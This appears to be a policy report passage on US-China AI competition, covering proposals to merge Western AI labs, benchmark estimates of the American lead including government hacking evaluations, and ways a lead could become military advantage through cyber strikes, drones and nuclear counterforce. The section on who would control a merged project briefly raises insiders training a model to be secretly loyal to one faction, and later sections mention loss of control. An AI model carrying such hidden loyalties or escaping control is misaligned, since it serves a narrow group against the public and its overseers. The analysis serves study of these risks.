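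The merger would help if pooling made the American project more capable. If its lead over the Chinese lab grew from 0.2 to 0.4, safety would rise to 0.5. But the model takes the number of teams, their capabilities and their enmity as given, so it leaves out the foreign rival's reaction to the merger. If China merged its own labs and restored the 0.2 gap, safety would fall back to 0.25. If Beijing also concluded from the merger that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity (*e*) would rise to 1 and safety would drop to 0.2, lower than before either country merged its labs.

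Less information can also reduce the risk. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 62.5 percent if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Teams that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut corners. A secretive national project might therefore be safer than an open one in this respect, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

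### Would one project be faster?

A merged project could work faster than separate labs, most obviously by combining their chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five leading American developers together had about three and a half times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. A merged project couldn't use all of that for research without cutting off its customers, but it could still run larger experiments than any one lab can now.

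The fullest analysis of this question is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It argues that a merged project would have more compute but would probably be more bureaucratic, and that having fewer independent teams might reduce innovation. Buying chips could also be slow, because other customers would already have ordered the current generation and the allied partnership would probably have to wait for the next one.

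If merging labs sped up a country's AI development, it could make the race safer, because a country with a longer lead can slow down when AI becomes dangerous and still finish first. Forethought doubts that a merged project would use its lead this way, since a government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Merging would also remove some useful competition. Rival labs have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and regulation might curb the worst effects of their race without a merger. The net effect on speed is unclear and probably depends most on whether the labs are shorter of chips or of ideas.

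### Would it be harder to rob?

A single project has fewer computer systems to defend and could get more help from the intelligence agencies. The allied-partnership proposal uses a five-level security scale from RAND, on which only the top two levels protect against a determined state. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three. To reach the top levels, a lab would have to vet its employees' finances and family ties, put them in windowless rooms without their phones, and often exclude foreign citizens. These measures would slow research and drive some people away, so a company is unlikely to accept them unless its competitors have to do the same.

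The need for better security is a good argument for government security rules but a weaker one for a merger, because Washington could impose the same rules on several labs and help them comply. A merged project would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it sooner and with more resources. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect model weights from terrorists and other less capable thieves than from China.

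Including allies increases the risk of espionage because it brings in more people. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. The allied-partnership proposal rates the partnership as less secure than a purely national project, even though the computers would stay in the United States under American security.

### Who would control it?

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western labs would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. Competing labs have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell their best models. A single project could keep its best model for itself. Insiders could also more easily train that model to be secretly loyal to one person or faction, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect it.

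Supporters of a merger can point out that power is already concentrated. The allied-partnership proposal describes a merger as going from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that centralisation may be crucial for governments to keep their monopoly on force, since a private lab with a sufficiently powerful AI could otherwise rival the state.

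But merging four labs into one national project removes a supplier's ability to refuse the government. Anthropic could deny the Pentagon two uses of Claude because it was a separate company with its own contract. Employees of a national project could object or resign, but the government would still have the model.

The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would offer only limited protection here. It could stop an unsafe training run, but it would have no say over the strategic use of a model it considered technically safe. Forethought suggests limiting the project to basic training and safety testing. The project would then share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would preserve some competition, but only as long as the government allowed it, because a monopoly, unlike competing labs, would not need to sell good models to survive.

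### Would it provoke rivals?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could steal the results and keep up if the project's security were weak, while strong security would give it more reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. An AI able to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home.

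Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose the rival holds back with probability *p*. The expected payoff is then 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, even a poor inspection system could sustain an agreement.

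This result depends mostly on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, holding back would be the better choice only if a country thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth less than 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and both countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing makes sense. In their example, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, it will build its own. An agreement therefore needs a way for each side to check on the other. They think outsiders could spot the huge data centres such a project needs, but concede that more efficient algorithms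 or training spread over many sites would make this harder.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival would start a war to stop an AI project, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack becomes more plausible if one side can see the other's AI improving itself rapidly.

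*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike in the 2013 model, a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from a safe win. When the states are almost level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe very bad. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A merger that lengthened the American lead could thus make Washington more cautious but leave its competitor racing. In the model, both states pause if each fears a catastrophe enough, so persuading Beijing of the danger could matter as much as staying ahead.

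Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American merger might provoke the competition it was meant to win. Forethought expects that China would respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal model weights. But Forethought also allows that China may lack the compute to keep up, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead and make the race less intense. China's small share of the world's AI chips makes this outcome possible, though having fewer chips would not stop China from stealing the weights.

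An allied project might look less threatening, because preparations for a surprise attack would be hard to hide from so many partners. But the plan would also deny China the best chips indefinitely, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. The allied-partnership proposal describes a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores development by a collaboration of governments, though Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue this research.

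These arguments don't count against every kind of cooperation between labs. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from trying to keep a general technological advantage, so their argument hardly applies to a scientific programme like Genesis.

### Why a company would join or refuse

The leading lab has the least reason to join, since it would have to share its advantage with its competitors. A lab that was falling behind, or couldn't pay for its next data centre, would gain better models and more chips by joining. Rising costs might push more labs into that position. Forethought replies that the market could support at least two projects if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, and that competition law discourages a monopoly.

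The government could offer AI companies money, data, protection from spies and less bureaucracy, and it could appeal to patriotism. These incentives would have to compete with the prospect of enormous private profits. Much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares, so executives and engineers would personally lose money if the project took over the most valuable work. The technology sector also makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index. Much of that value depends on expected profits from AI, so any administration would worry about a market crash. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars.

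Chip sales would give the government more leverage over labs. Under the allied plan, chip makers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. A lab outside it could still train models, but on older chips, so even the leading lab would eventually have to join or fall behind.

It is less clear whether an American president could impose such a system alone. The allied-partnership proposal treats the Defense Production Act mainly as a power to have government orders filled first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act also lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. Read literally, that might let the government reserve the necessary computing power for its own project, effectively banning private frontier training. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. A company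 that wanted to stay out could sue, and even a few months of litigation could use up much of the lead the merger was supposed to protect.

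## Tests and benchmarks: how large the American lead is

How much of its lead the United States would lose during a few months in court depends on how long the lead is. Most estimates from 2026 put the best released Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, such as maths problems or software bugs, that evaluators give to many models and score in the same way. Evaluators disagree about which tasks to use, which models to compare, and how to turn a difference in scores into time.

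### From scores to months

To express a lead in months, analysts take the follower's score and find the date when the leader first reached it. Epoch AI has a scale suited to this, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These models, all American, held the record from then until the summer of 2026:

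| Model | Developer | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
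| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. The first American model to reach that level, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out 133 days earlier.

A simpler method, dividing the gap in points by the record's yearly rise, gives nearly the same answer. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, by about 5 points. That gap equals about 4.3 months of progress.

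The shortcut for converting points to months works only while progress is steady. Before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the record rose by 6 points a year, so a 5-point gap would have meant ten months. The shortcut also fails when the top score jumps. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 6 points above the earlier trend. That release put every rival further behind in points, but it didn't change the date when an American model had first reached their scores. Jumps like this may help explain why Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points for open-weight models corresponds to only four months, when a trend of 14 points a year would imply almost seven.

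The 133-day estimate of the lag is also more precise than the tests can support. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that range would have put the model seven months behind, and a score at the top would have put it less than three months behind.

Even with fixed scores, the size of the lead depends on how it is counted. When Epoch AI compares the United States with China, it treats scores within one point as equal and counts from the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.2, a level GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier. Under Epoch AI's rule the lag is six and a half months, because GPT-5 counts as DeepSeek's equal and held the record until October 2025. By the same rule, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months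 from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4.

### CAISI's eight months

The US government's estimate of the lead is at the high end. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

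CAISI combined the results with a technique based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. If pupils sit different exam papers, a teacher can't simply compare their percentages, because some papers are harder. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the benchmark tasks as questions. In its version, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

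*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

On CAISI's ability scale, a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 200 points of ability roughly triples its odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

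The gap varied widely between areas. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on all three tests, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6. In hacking, CAISI estimated from some of the tasks that it would solve 32 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI found a similar pattern in November 2025 when it tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. That model slightly beat GPT-5 on one maths competition (93 percent to 92) but solved 40 percent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved about 74 percent. An average over five equally weighted areas therefore depends a good deal on which areas are chosen, and a government that cared mostly about hacking would see a larger American lead than one that cared mostly about mathematics.

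DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI attributes the difference between those results and its own to the choice of benchmarks, and says it committed to its list before seeing any results. Two of CAISI's tests aren't public. One is a set of abstract puzzles, and the other is PortBench, a set of tasks written by CAISI in which models translate software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent on the puzzles and 44 percent on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 79 and 78 percent.

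There is good reason to keep tests private, because public tasks and their answers end up in training data, so a model can do well on them without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. But outsiders can't check private tests, which is a reasonable objection, especially when a government body uses them to grade a foreign rival and they contribute so much to the gap. Epoch AI's index does support CAISI's figure, since it puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight and a half months behind GPT-5 by a simple comparison of release dates.

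The choice of which Chinese model to measure is a more serious problem. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 on Epoch AI's index, less than two points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was only five months behind the American record. That record had barely moved between August and November 2025, so the small difference in score changed the lag by more than three months. The two Chinese models' error ranges overlap, so either could be the better one. Any figure from five to eight months is therefore defensible as the lag of China's best model in April 2026.

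CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of only one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini by ruling out American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token (tokens are the word fragments by which developers bill for use). That is a fair way to find the closest competitor, but it doesn't measure how much a customer would save by switching from a leading American model.

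The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, compared model costs in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, at list prices. A country whose models are months behind but 45 times cheaper may still use AI more widely.

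### Why the estimates differ

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much shorter lag for a newer Chinese model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because the model's score stayed the same. An analyst who measures on the day of a Chinese release will therefore find a smaller gap than one who measures a month later.

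The 2.7-point gap in Stanford's survey for March 2026 could also mean a lag of several months. In July, Kimi K3 scored about 3 percent less than Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, which corresponded to a lag of more than four months. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent less than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, but its lag was only three months. The lag depends on how fast the leader's score was rising as well as on the percentage gap, so the Stanford figure doesn't justify Quartz's conclusion that the gap had nearly closed.

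The difference between CAISI's eight months and Raschka's three is harder to explain. Some of the narrowing is probably real, since Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in July than DeepSeek V4 Pro had been in April on the same index. Some of it comes from differences between the tests. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 133 days on Epoch AI's index, even though he counted from a later date, which should have made the lag longer. Someone would have to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on CAISI's nine benchmarks to separate the two effects.

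Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is a mistake to measure several years of models with any single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to the era of its design. On CAISI's maths tests, for example, all four models compared scored between 90 and 100 percent, so the results barely distinguished them. A follower will always seem to catch up on a test where the leader already has a near-perfect score. New, harder tests exaggerate the lead if their designers choose tasks that only the current leader can do.

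One alternative is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can take a human before a model fails at it half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, although a slight change in either rate would move that date a lot.

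Mozilla and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI found the two gaps very similar up to 2025, because nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American leaders were closed. That is becoming less true. In May 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max only through an API, and it scored 2.5 points more than the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. As long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's lag is no larger than the open-weight lag.

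Together, these estimates suggest that the American lead in released general-purpose models was around three to five months in the second half of 2026, and longer on unfamiliar tasks that take many steps.

### The gap in hacking ability

Outsiders have better measurements of hacking than of any other military use of AI. AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 with those of the leading closed models. Most of the best open-weight models were Chinese. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, and by the summer of 2026 the gap had narrowed to four to seven months.

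The figures of four and seven months come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. GLM-5.2 got as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but they are closer to what a military hacking unit would want from a model.

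Later in July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model must turn each vulnerability into a working attack and gets credit for every stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

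The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it in none of the 41 samples, while the American models averaged 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a cyber range, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

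These scores are consistent with a lag of four to seven months. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. After a jump like that, a model at the level of the previous winter is only a few months behind but far less capable. The same lead in months is therefore worth much more to a country just after a breakthrough than when progress is slow.

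Kimi K3's lag also seems to have been larger in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that distilled Claude would learn little about hacking from its answers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate Epoch AI index for hacking in October and put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 could still do harm. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

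By December a Chinese model had matched where the American frontier was in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. On the first, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. The models had the same tools, and AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

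Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete an attack, and they can reveal a large difference between two models, but they can't rank two models that are close. After three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent, and after two, from 3 to 56 percent (95 percent confidence intervals). Even if both models had a true success rate of 25 percent, they would finish with different counts about four times out of five. The July result is much more certain. If the 41 vulnerabilities are a fair sample, a model that fails on all of them probably has a true success rate below about 7 percent, while the American models succeeded on almost half.

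American developers also had stronger models by December. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed AISI's most difficult range, Zero Energy, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to anyone with a computer has risen. None of the ranges had human defenders, so the results are better evidence about the gap between models than about the danger to a well-guarded military network.

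### The lead in compute

The American lead in compute, roughly sevenfold since 2022 by Epoch AI's count, also looks far longer than the lead in models when measured in time. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. If China's total grew at the same pace, it would need nearly three doublings, or a little over two years, to reach the present American level.

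Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) predicts that the gap will widen. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. The Huawei figures compare only two companies, so they leave out the foreign chips that Chinese labs buy, smuggle or rent, and the chips that Google and Amazon make for American labs.

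Anthropic argues that a lead in compute eventually becomes a durable lead in models, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. So far the evidence for this is weak. China's lag in models shrank from 14 months in 2024 to well under a year in 2026, despite its shortage of chips. Anthropic says this is because Chinese labs have talented staff, get around the export controls and distil American models. If that's right, Washington could lengthen the American lead by stopping the evasion and distillation, and Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. That estimate depends on future policy, so benchmarks can't test it yet.

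Compute also matters because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which benchmarks don't measure. If two countries had equally good models but one could run seven times as many copies, that country would be stronger.

### Why the lead is easy to misjudge

Raschka notes that American labs may have reached a given score months before they released a model. Chinese labs may have done the same. If American labs hold back their best models for four months on average and Chinese labs for one, a public lead of three months is an actual lead of six. Nobody outside the labs knows either number, so a rival government has to guess, as American officials did with Soviet missile numbers in the 1950s. CAISI's early access gives the US government a better view of American models, but not of Chinese ones.

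Weak elicitation can also distort the results. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance by giving it suitable instructions, tools and time. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to optimise its setup for them. A token limit can have the same effect, since a model that reasons at length may use up its allowance while it could still make progress. CAISI notes that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such limits and the instructions it gives. To check its setup for mistakes, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results before relying on its other tests.

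The treatment of safeguards, by contrast, may make the American lead look larger than it is for some users. In July, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on American models to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for a government that can get the same versions, but an ordinary criminal can't. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, so the Chinese model could be more useful to someone without special access.

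Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, either on purpose or by training on material that resembles them. When a follower does this, it looks closer to the leader than it is, which may explain some of the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight. Leaders can do it too, so a public benchmark might exaggerate the ability of both countries' models and still show roughly the right gap.

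Many of the organizations that assess the American lead have an interest in the result. CAISI's parent department administers the export controls on China. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants those controls tightened. It describes American models as "at least several months ahead", which suits its case for tighter controls because a lead of that size is worth protecting but still small enough to cause alarm. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, says in its report that open models have "caught up" on capability and price, but the chart below that claim shows the best open model 5 points behind on Epoch AI's index.

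In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted Kimi K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, chose and published for the model's launch. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5, which was already five weeks old, on only 12. China's best model therefore trailed an American model on these tests, and the result deserves more trust because it goes against Moonshot's interest.

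## Theory: how a lead could become a military advantage

A lead of a few months would be worth most if it could bring a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as a technological or other advantage large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adopts his definition and adds that the dominant actor could be a company as well as a state. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses a narrower test, under which a state has a decisive advantage if it could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

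Pimpale's version is easier to apply because it is based on something that would physically have to happen, but it leaves out politics. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani point out that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons in the world and didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union. A lead in AI mostly affects a country's ability to disarm a rival, and has less effect on its willingness to try or its ability to govern the result.

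### What a few months are worth

If AI improves by a factor of *g* every year, a lead of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of *g*^(*L*/12). Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier. With *g* = 6, a lead of 3 months puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.6, a lead of 8 months by 3.3, and a lead of 24 months by 36.

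These factors measure compute rather than fighting power. A rival whose methods are three months behind needs 1.6 times as much compute to train an equally good model. That is a minor disadvantage, much smaller than the sevenfold American lead in compute, which equals about 13 months of efficiency gains.

The numbers grow quickly if AI takes over AI research. If research ran twice as fast, two years of gains would fit into one, and *g* would be 36 instead of 6:

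| Lead | Present pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| 8 months | 3.3 | 11 | 390 |
| 24 months | 36 | 1,300 | 60 million |

At ten times the present pace, even a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 88. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", but only with such rapid progress, in an "intelligence explosion" where AI systems improve their successors so fast that a few months separate human-level AI from something far better. For slower progress, he describes a lead of one to three years, which he compares to the American technological advantage in the Gulf War.

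The table assumes that the fast pace lasts and that the follower stays the same number of months behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a belief that the gap would widen by itself, because the better AI would also be better at AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt this. Returns to more compute and data may diminish, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. The follower can also distil the leader's model or steal it. And an intelligence explosion that fast would make it more likely that the leader loses control of its AI, in which case no country has the advantage.

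A small factor could still matter if it crosses a threshold. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of military planning, where some moves look attractive at first but turn out to be traps several steps later. If a trap takes twelve steps to close, a planner who can see ten steps ahead will walk into it, and one who can see thirteen can set it. Nobody knows how common such thresholds are in war, so it is hard to say how often a factor of 1.6 would be enough to cross one.

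### Hacking command systems

Hacking requires less new hardware than any other proposed route to military dominance, so it may be where a lead in AI models could turn into power fastest. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of RAND, Mitre (2025) imagines a lab announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. The country with that model might find enough flaws in an enemy's networks to launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. Aschenbrenner goes further and suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down whole armed forces.

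The need for physical access limits cyberattacks. Armed forces can air-gap their most important systems, or keep them disconnected from outside networks, so that an attacker needs a person or a device to carry the malicious program inside. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response automatically.

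An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the defender might notice and mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. The attacker has to practise on a model of the network, built from whatever its spies have learned. Any damage would probably be temporary. Winter-Levy therefore sees hacking mainly as a way to delay the enemy's response while other weapons strike.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks good hackers on both sides might make war slightly less likely. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he points out that commanders who suspect a hidden flaw in their own systems will hesitate to start any complicated operation. The dangerous case is when only one country can repair its own flaws and blind the other's forces.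 Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic, but he thinks such an advantage could greatly help ordinary military operations for a short time.

### Faster weapons research

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Pruet and colleagues illustrate what such a speedup could mean for submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the world would have a century's worth of progress in the field by 2040. The US Navy is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where the Navy could have expected it to be at the end of that boat's life. They present this as an example rather than a forecast, and say that nobody can yet measure how much AI speeds up science.

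Testing and production are the bottleneck in developing weapons. A hypothetical weapon might need three years of research and six years of trials, factory building and training. If AI made the research ten times faster, the weapon would still take 6.3 years instead of nine. AI can shorten the other six years too, but less easily, because engines and ships need physical trials and concrete needs time to set. Fearon adds that every new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people and departments who want different things. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to reform its defence industry, which he sees as more a test of government than of AI.

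Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, made a similar point, comparing armed forces that can't absorb new technology to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

### Drones in great numbers

*Situational Awareness* also predicts autonomous drone swarms, and eventually billions of drones from robot factories. Software can make each drone more useful and let one operator direct many, but it can't replace the motors, batteries and explosives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that a country can quickly turn a lead in AI into military dominance, partly because military strength depends on having many of the most important weapons. An army with slightly better software but a tenth as many drones as its opponent would probably lose. Competition in drones may therefore favour China, which is behind in models but strong in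 robotics and manufacturing.

Aschenbrenner also describes a version that would need few factories, in which an attacker threatens to kill every enemy leader with a small swarm of drones. But small drones don't fly far, so the attacker would have to know where the leaders are and get the drones close to them.

Drones and better targeting may also help defenders more than attackers. Fearon argues that an army has to cross open ground to take territory, which exposes it to enemy fire. A country with better AI could then still be unable to conquer a neighbour that has somewhat worse AI and plenty of drones.

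### Finding and destroying nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to devastate an attacker after absorbing its first strike. To remove that capability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons at once, prevent the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could make this possible through better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

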